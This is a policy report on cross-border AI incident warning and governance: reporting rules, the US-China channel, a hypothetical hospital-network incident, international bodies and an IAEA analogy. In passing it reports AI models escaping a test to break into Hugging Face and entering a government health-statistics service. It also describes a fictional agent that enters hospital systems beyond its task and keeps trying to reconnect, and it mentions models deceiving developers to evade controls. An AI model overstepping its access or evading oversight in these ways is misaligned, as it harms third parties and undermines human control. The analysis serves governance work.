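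Some harms from AI are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If countries treated that as an emergency, they would be on constant alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. Governments could probably handle most of these harms through regular reports and keep the emergency channel for events that need a response within hours.

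The researchers chose the test cases and judged their own criteria, so the results are better evidence of gaps than of how often the criteria would work. They also accepted existing legal exemptions, which is why an incident of military targeting with AI came out as "discard".

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a shorter definition. It would cover stolen models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, and serious loss of control. Companies would have about 72 hours to report, and an AI agent can do a great deal in that time. The article compares this deadline with practice in nuclear power and public health, but 72 hours is much longer than the nuclear convention's "forthwith" or the WHO's 24 hours.

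### Who has to report an AI incident today?

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as some medical software | The system's provider | The authority in the EU country where the incident happened | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
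| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for the same kind of disruption, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
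| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state government | 72 hours |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | Whoever runs the reporting system | None |

Reporting deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, or decides that one has happened, not from when the harm begins. The OECD's framework provides a standard reporting form but doesn't require anyone to report. The form has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, and would let governments compare reports from different countries. That would be useful for studying trends, but the framework can't serve as a warning system because it sets no deadline.

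Both the EU and California usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer in California that discovers someone has stolen its model has no duty to report the theft until it leads to harm. The one clear exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. California's law also sets very high thresholds for catastrophic harm, including death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage.

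The EU's rules for banks are more practical. They use several smaller thresholds, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours or reaches two or more EU countries. A bank's staff can check most of these during the incident. Banks must also combine incidents that have the same cause.

Nearly all these reports go from a company to a government. Within the EU, national authorities pass reports of serious incidents on to the European Commission, but the AI Act doesn't require them to notify governments outside the EU. California's law doesn't require the state to notify foreign governments either. The World Internet Conference's survey found that few countries have set up stable arrangements of their own for warning others.

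### Would these rules have helped in the Hugging Face breach?

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. During those five days, another company that saw similar activity on its machines would have had no reason to call OpenAI.

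California's law might not have required a report. The breach injured nobody, so the trigger most likely to have applied is the one for deceptive models, and lawyers could dispute whether escaping from a test counts as deceiving the developer. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits better. But those reports go to the AI Office, and the companies that most needed a warning were the ones the models might have attacked next.

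In another incident, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI disclosed the incident and reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The harm was small, but an American company's model had entered a foreign government's system, which is a good reason for the two governments to have a way to discuss such incidents.

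### A hospital network, hour by hour

Suppose a software company in San Francisco leaves an AI agent working over the weekend. The company built the agent on another developer's frontier model. Nobody at the company intends an attack, but while trying to complete its task, the agent gets into a computer system shared by five Belgian hospitals and changes settings, which stops laboratory results from reaching doctors.

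| Hour | In Belgium | In California |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, 2 a.m. The agent changes the settings. | Friday, 5 p.m. The company's staff go home. |
| 2 | Night staff stop receiving results. Technical support suspects a failed update. | Nobody has noticed anything. |
| 5 | The hospitals disconnect their network, switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. | The agent keeps trying to reconnect. |
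| 8 | Technicians trace the intruder to an American cloud provider and tell Belgium's national cybersecurity centre. | It is 1 a.m. on Saturday. |
| 10 | The centre contacts the cloud provider and CISA, the American cyber agency. | The complaint joins a queue at the provider. |
| 14 | The hospitals cancel operations planned for Monday. | The provider forwards the complaint to the company's office address, where nobody reads it until Monday. |
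| 26 | Technicians are still looking for what the intruder changed. | An engineer checks the agent from home, sees that it has been on someone else's machines and shuts it down. |
| 64 | Monday, 6 p.m. The hospitals are still using paper. | Monday, 9 a.m. The company tells the model's developer. |

The Belgian side works as the law intends. EU cybersecurity rules give hospitals 24 hours to send an early warning about a serious incident, and these hospitals send one a few hours after the trouble starts. The national centre can also warn the rest of the EU.

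The warning process first fails at hour 10. Nobody in Belgium knows that an AI agent is responsible, so the centre reports an ordinary cyberattack. CISA is a sensible agency to call, but it can't see which of the cloud provider's customers is using the machine. The provider can, but none of the AI reporting rules in the table above gives it a deadline for finding the customer or stopping the agent, and the agent runs for another 16 hours.

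The more serious break comes at hour 26, when the engineer has stopped the agent and has its log, which lists every setting it changed. The hospitals could use that list to repair their system quickly, and they need to know that the intruder won't come back. But California's law applies to developers of frontier models, and this company is only a customer of one, so it has no duty under that law to report. Its lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

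The developer knows by hour 64, and its reporting deadlines run from then. If it has signed the EU code and the disruption counts as irreversible, its report is due two days later, at hour 112. If the incident counts as a cybersecurity breach, the developer has until hour 184, a week after the hospitals went offline. In California, it may have 15 days to report, or no duty to report if no patient was injured. Even the earliest of these reports would arrive too late to help the hospitals recover.

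The EU's AI Office would then have the developer's report and Belgium's cybersecurity centre would have the hospitals', but someone would have to notice that both described the same event. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers for an international response can work only if it is clear which information each party has at each point. In this case, the people who need the most useful information don't know whom to ask for it, and those who have it are not required to share it.

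Two changes would help more than a shorter deadline for developers. The law could require whoever runs an agent to tell the victim, or a national contact, as soon as they find that it has entered someone else's system. The law could also require cloud providers to keep someone on duty at night who can reach a customer or suspend an agent. With both changes, the agent might stop at hour 11, and the hospitals might have the log by lunchtime on Saturday.

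A country without a national response team would fare worse, because the hospitals' technicians would have nobody to call at hour 8. Responding would also be harder if the company were in China. China's only known agreed channel for AI incidents is with the United States, so Belgium would have to rely on contacts between response teams or on its embassy.

### The channel between the United States and China

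US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 September 2026 that his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

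*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes short statements from the US and Chinese governments, both promising a "bilateral communication channel". The next session of their dialogue was due "by November" according to the American statement and "in November" according to the Chinese one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said each country would use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

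It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed at that meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it mentions neither a separate session of the dialogue nor progress on the incident channel. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised session, or they may have missed the planned date.

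Military hotlines between the United States and China show that a channel can exist for years and still fail when it is needed. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, senior Chinese officials didn't answer the US ambassador's calls for hours. In 2008, the two countries agreed to set up a direct telephone link between their defence ministries. But Kurt Campbell, then the White House's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

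China has also suspended military contacts to show displeasure. It cancelled talks between Chinese and US commanders in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries were still planning to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

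A channel for AI incidents has some advantages over a military hotline. A country warned that a foreign AI agent is inside its power grid can act on the warning at once, even if it distrusts the sender. Technicians can also talk to each other directly. If an American response team tells its Chinese counterpart that a company's AI agent has escaped and gives the network addresses it is using, neither side has to discuss political disputes such as Taiwan. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

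However, a government that warns others about a model from its own country admits that a company on its territory has lost control of something, and may also reveal how capable the model is. The government that receives the warning has to decide whether the reported accident is really an attack. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes also cites, warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act.

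The channel would be more credible if both sides used it when nothing was wrong. Operators in Washington and Moscow traditionally ran hourly tests of the hotline their governments set up in 1963, so they would quickly have noticed if nobody was at the other end. American and Chinese technicians could exchange a test message every day and a practice warning every few months. If one side stopped answering during a political quarrel, the other would at least find out before an emergency.

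### Agreeing on a response in advance

A warning is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would make companies and governments plan their responses in advance. An independent panel with rotating members would write a set of emergency scenarios. Every participant, including cloud providers, would then file a plan for each relevant scenario, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside.

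A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps. In the hospital case, it might find that the Belgian centre planned to call the cloud provider, while the provider planned to email the customer. The authority could point this out before an emergency, when it would be easy to fix. The emergencies could be public, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the detailed plans, because they would be useful to an attacker.

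Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power, eligibility for government contracts or lighter regulation. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The simplest version needs only a list of emergencies, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It could start within one country, between two friendly governments or in a single industry, and grow later if the participants use compatible procedures.

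Nobody has yet tried the registry, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. The panel might choose the wrong emergencies, and companies might influence the choice to keep awkward ones off the list. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or mistake filing a plan for being prepared. Exercises are the best protection against these last two problems, because they can test whether an organisation that promises to suspend an agent within an hour can do it.

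Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that countries prepare for severe cross-border incidents by using compatible categories and a common set of facts in each report, naming national contacts, setting up secure channels and holding joint exercises. The channels would build on existing ones, so response teams wouldn't have to learn a new system for AI. The paper came out on 8 December 2026, according to Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (2026).

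Microsoft also wants governments to treat three kinds of communication separately. The law would require companies to report certain critical incidents. Companies would work directly with responders to contain an attack, and they would have legal protection when they shared near misses and early warnings. This separation would have helped the Belgian hospitals, because the engineer in San Francisco could have sent them the log without first working out whether the company had to file a formal report.

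Some of Microsoft's other proposals would make a warning easier to send. Microsoft wants every agent to have its own identity and an accountable owner, with records that someone outside the company can check. It also wants the most consequential systems to have an external brake that can pause or shut them down. If the agent in the hospital case had carried such an identity, the Belgian technicians might have known by hour 8 that it was an AI agent and who owned it. But these measures depend on companies' cooperation, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private machines would leave the identity out.

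Microsoft sells cloud computing and security software, so it has a commercial interest in which rules governments choose. But the basic parts of its plan for cross-border incidents are cheap and don't favour any one company. Any two governments could exchange phone numbers and agree on a one-page incident form within weeks.

Reviews after an incident would take longer to arrange, because people have to be willing to describe their own mistakes. Aviation is a useful model because international rules call for investigating serious near misses as well as crashes, to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Investigators following this model would ask why OpenAI's staff let the test behind the Hugging Face breach continue after an alarm, and share the answer with every other company that runs such tests. Companies will be reluctant to take part if the findings can be used against them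 in court, so governments would have to decide how much of a review to keep out of lawsuits without preventing victims from getting compensation.

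## Which existing bodies and agreements could do this work?

No existing body can do all the work described so far, but several could do parts of it. The main candidates are the United Nations' scientific panel and dialogue on AI, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies), a network of AI safety institutes, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a new organisation China founded in Shanghai. The table compares them on membership, mandate, legal force, technical skill and speed.

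| Body | US and China | Mandate | Legal force | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, but the US opposed its appointment | Summarise the evidence | None | High, but it runs no tests | One report a year, with short briefs in between |
| UN Global Dialogue | Both | Discuss AI governance | None | Relies on the panel | One more meeting planned, in May 2027 |
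| OECD and the G7's Hiroshima framework | US only | Collect data, set principles, publish companies' reports | None | Strong on data and policy | Fast at collecting news, slow at changing rules |
| Network of AI safety institutes | US only | Improve and compare tests of AI models | None | The highest of the group | Months for each joint test |
| Council of Europe convention | US has signed but not ratified; China has done neither | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds countries that ratify it, once in force | Little of its own | Years |
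| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Promote cooperation and development | A treaty sets it up, but it has announced no binding safety rules | Unproven | Unproven |

The task determines which of these qualities matters most. A warning about an escaped AI agent has to arrive within hours, but two countries can exchange one on their own. Speed matters less for a DNA screening standard, which can take years to write but needs every country that has suppliers to take part.

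### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts from all regions of the world. The dialogue is a meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with those other groups. It was the first discussion of AI anywhere for 111 of the participating countries, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

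The session produced no binding commitments, and some experts who discussed it with Tanner and colleagues found it abstract. The most useful result may be the survey conducted beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. For resilience, these priorities largely overlap, since a country that trains a national response team both gains capacity and becomes safer.

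The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time evidence of it is clear.

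The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but it leaves the hard policy choices to a dialogue with no power to make them.

Even an annual report ages quickly. If the doubling continues, agents will have three to eight times as much capacity when the next report appears. The panel also writes short briefs on single topics, which may suit a fast-moving subject better. One, from 22 November, found that AI models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

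Both bodies have short mandates. The panel's lasts three years, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue. American support is also weak. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's appointment in February 2026, and it sent a White House adviser rather than a minister to Geneva.

### The OECD and the Hiroshima framework

China isn't a member of the OECD, but it has accepted some of the organisation's work. The OECD agreed on AI principles in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, based its own principles on them a few weeks later.

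The OECD's main strength is collecting comparable information. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers cases from news reports around the world, and the OECD says the UN panel used it for the July report. The monitor can show whether a type of incident is becoming more common, but it can't warn anyone of a new one because it relies on press reports.

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

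A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers could compare their answers more easily than documents that each company writes in its own way. But the companies write the answers themselves, and nobody checks them. Tanner and colleagues report that an update in May 2026 added more data sources. When G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a month later, they discussed sharing information about incidents, but their final texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

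### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes know the most about frontier models because they test them. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the institutes' network in November 2024. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

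The members have mostly learned about testing methods from their joint tests. In a 2024 trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the next exercise, several institutes tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check software's grading of the models' answers.

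An exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks and their tendency to leak private information. The results depended on choices such as how many attempts the testers gave an agent. The testers also learned to read the full record of what an agent did, because a final score can hide a dangerous step or a failure caused by a broken test.

Countries need these findings before they can rely on one another's work. If Kenya wants to use a British test result, it has to know whether a Kenyan team would have got the same result, and whether the model is equally safe in Kiswahili.

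The network can't make a company provide access to a model, so each institute has to negotiate its own agreements. The American institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute in a country with no large AI company has much less bargaining power.

Test results can also help people who have no access to the model. If an institute finds that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, water companies elsewhere need to secure their controllers before that ability becomes widely available. The network would be more useful for resilience if its members agreed to send such findings quickly to national cyber agencies, including those of countries outside the network.

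### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU have signed it. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

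Countries that ratify the treaty must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. These duties apply fully to public authorities. For private companies, each country can either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

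The convention would help someone whose government used a faulty algorithm to refuse them a benefit. It would do much less for a hospital whose computers an AI agent had disabled, because it sets up no emergency contacts and sets no deadline for warning other countries. Its members could still use their regular meetings to share lessons from serious incidents, since the treaty asks them to exchange information about AI's effects on rights.

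### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

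President Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and they thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments.

It is too early to tell whether they are right, but WAICO could be useful even without strong rules. The same experts noted that China has helped other countries build AI capacity more through open-weight models than through diplomatic promises. Hugging Face used one of these models, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in in July. WAICO could teach its members' response teams to run such models on their own machines, so that they depend less on a foreign supplier during an attack.

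A country can belong to rival groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO in July. In September, it signed a largely Western call for international control of frontier AI. A country with ties to both groups could pass technical warnings between Washington and Beijing when the two governments aren't speaking.

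### What the summits committed anyone to

World leaders have also met at four large AI summits since 2023. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together on it. Their declaration, which Digital Watch calls a world first, set no rules, but the summit led to the International AI Safety Report. Leading AI companies also agreed to give governments early access to their models, though *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) found few details of how this would work.

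In Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and to stop developing or deploying a system if they couldn't keep those risks low enough. B360's *AI companies make safety promise at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that governments agreed at the same meeting to build the network of safety institutes. The network exists, and several companies have published plans. But each company decides for itself what counts as too much risk, so it also decides whether it has kept its promise.

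The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted its focus from safety to investment and economic opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that the meeting revealed deep divisions instead of continuing the work begun at Bletchley. China signed the final statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

In New Delhi in February 2026, a larger group of more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about spreading the benefits of AI. Its main subjects were access, skills and economic development. Several AI companies separately promised to share data about how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages.

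The summits produced broader agreement as the promises became less demanding. Their most useful results came from giving a named group a specific job, such as writing a report or testing a model.

### The Paris Call

President Macron hosted a smaller meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026. The participants' declaration, known as the Paris Call, appears in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

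The signatories' most specific promises are the following:

- Developers will build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.
- The participants will publish the results of their tests in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details, and create a shared public collection of testing tools and methods.
- Policymakers will offer whistleblowers safe and confidential ways to report serious risks.

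The promise about internal use covers the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face breach. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

The signatories were more cautious about warnings. They called rapid alert systems essential and recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They set no date for deciding and named nobody to run an alert system. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

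Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they can sell in a country's market. That would put pressure on Google and Meta, which want European customers. The signatories would first have to turn phrases such as "where appropriate" into rules that a court could apply.

### Bridgetown and the request for a global framework

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. That September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

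In its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that AI systems run on, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. These pools could also run defensive AI models during a cyberattack.

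Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. A kill switch would help if the danger came from a service Barbadians had bought, but it wouldn't stop an agent attacking from abroad or an open-weight model someone had already downloaded. It could also disable the tools the bank's defenders were using.

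António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Most of these measures are preventive, but the help for weaker countries and the openness about incidents would build resilience.

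A year is enough time to negotiate a narrow agreement. Countries adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Mostly friendly countries took about two years to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, which covers far more, and then had to ratify it. Governments that want a result by November 2027 could begin with a list of emergency contacts and a common form for warnings, and leave independent oversight for later.

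Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to lead the effort. The natural place to negotiate is the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The United States looks unlikely to agree to the more ambitious parts. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

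### Which body suits which task?

The UN panel is the best choice for producing shared evidence because every country has a stake in it. The International AI Safety Report covers much of the same ground, and Bengio leads both efforts, so the two teams could divide the work, with the safety report covering the models' abilities in depth and the panel examining how well countries are prepared. The panel has less reason to worry about politics if it describes what protected people in past incidents and leaves each government to draw its own conclusions.

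The safety institutes have the skills to develop common tests, but without China they could end up with one set of tests while China develops another. In July, at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their testing resources. The union is a UN agency to which both the United States and China belong. Chinese and Western institutes could start by running the same tests on the same open-weight model and comparing the results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or join the other's organisation.

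**Warnings.** None of the bodies in the table can deliver an urgent warning. Networks of cyber response teams already send urgent warnings about ordinary attacks, and they are the best starting point for AI incidents that involve computers. They could use the OECD's reporting form, with only a few questions required in the first hours. The OECD could collect the completed forms for research after the emergency.

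Many organisations want to help weaker countries, but few have money for it. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July with about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives, has made it a priority to reach the 2.2 billion people still offline. WAICO also promises help. All of them may pay for computers and training in how to use AI, while nobody pays for the security staff a country needs when something goes wrong. A donor could reduce that risk by setting aside a fixed share of each grant for defence.

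### Tasks that nobody performs

Several important jobs are not assigned to any organisation. For example, no international organisation has an office that receives warnings of AI incidents day and night and passes them to every country at risk, although the nuclear and health systems both have one.

Countries also have no agreed way to request emergency help with an AI incident. After Chernobyl, they adopted a second convention, under which a country hit by a nuclear accident can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to arrange experts and equipment from other members. A small country facing an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals has to contact its allies itself, and they may be under attack too.

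Nobody outside an AI company and its own government can check what the company says about its most capable systems. The Paris Call asks for independent evaluators, but each company still decides when to give them access.

Victims in other countries have no simple way to get compensation. Mottley's bank would probably have to sue in a foreign court and prove which company's agent was responsible. Policymakers in Paris recognised that laws should settle who is responsible when harm crosses borders, but didn't propose an answer.

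Finally, nobody has the job of calling governments together when AI reaches a dangerous new level of ability. In September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for an institution that could do this, set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The experiments on unknown thresholds suggest that governments will struggle to agree on where the danger begins, but they can meet without agreeing on that. They could choose a particular test result as the trigger, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and meet whenever a model reaches it.

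### Would an agency like the IAEA work?

Altman suggested an international agency like the IAEA in 2023 and returned to the idea in his Delhi speech in February 2026. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, want a system modelled on the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A candidate to succeed Guterres has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

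Nuclear inspection is a form of bookkeeping. In most countries, it works as follows:

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors visit the sites to count, weigh and sample the material. They leave seals and cameras behind so that they can tell whether anyone has moved it.
3. The agency compares the inspectors' measurements with the government's records. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon.
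4. If the government can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

Inspections have caught cheating. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But inspectors couldn't force the country to stop, and it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they were checking the sites that Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look elsewhere, but only in countries that agree to them.

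An AI agency would lack most of what makes nuclear inspections possible. Nuclear inspectors can tell when 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a store of 100, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no loss to detect. AI also has no threshold equivalent to those 8 kilograms, because nobody knows what level of ability makes a model too dangerous. And inspectors who could examine a model closely enough to judge it would learn secrets worth billions to a competitor.

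The advanced chips used to train and run the largest AI models are the closest thing to plutonium. They are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips, but a count wouldn't show what a model had learned, and it would miss a stolen or open-weight model running on a small number of machines.

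Politics is an even bigger obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections it requires of other members. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted, so an AI treaty would be almost useless unless both agreed to be inspected.

Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs. An AI agency could offer access to advanced models and computing power. But countries can already download capable models for free, so the offer would be worth less than reactor technology was in the 1960s.

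The system also took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it opened in 1957, and the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries took effect only in 1970.

Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA runs a round-the-clock emergency centre, passes on warnings, arranges help after accidents and trains people in poorer countries. An AI agency could do all of this without seeing inside any company's models, and governments could set it up much sooner than an inspection system. When someone proposes an "IAEA for AI", it helps to ask which role they mean, because inspection would support limits on dangerous systems, while an emergency centre would help countries cope with the systems that already exist.

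### Lessons from climate, aviation and finance

The UN's AI panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research since 1988. Government representatives approve the summary of each major climate report line by line, which makes it hard for them to reject the findings afterwards. It also slows the work, and full assessments come about six years apart. At the rate the AI panel reported, AI agents' capacity would grow more than a thousandfold in that time. The AI panel's experts can publish faster because governments don't negotiate their text, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

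Aviation offers a better model for standards. The United States and China both belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards and checks whether each country can enforce them. A country that can't meet a standard has to tell the others. The agency can't punish anyone, but the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. Those countries therefore have a strong reason to improve, and other countries often help them do it.

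Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call would work in a similar way. It should influence companies that want foreign customers. It would have little effect on criminals, because an AI agent, unlike an airliner, can cross a border without permission.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney led from 2011 to 2018. Officials from the major economies, including the United States and China, agree on standards at the Board and apply them at home, using their existing powers over banks. The Board has no treaty and can't give orders.

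Governments created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They moved that quickly because they were expanding an existing forum. The safety institutes' network could grow in the same way, though its members would first need more authority in their own countries. Most AI safety institutes can examine a model only if the company agrees, whereas a bank regulator can demand to see a bank's accounts.

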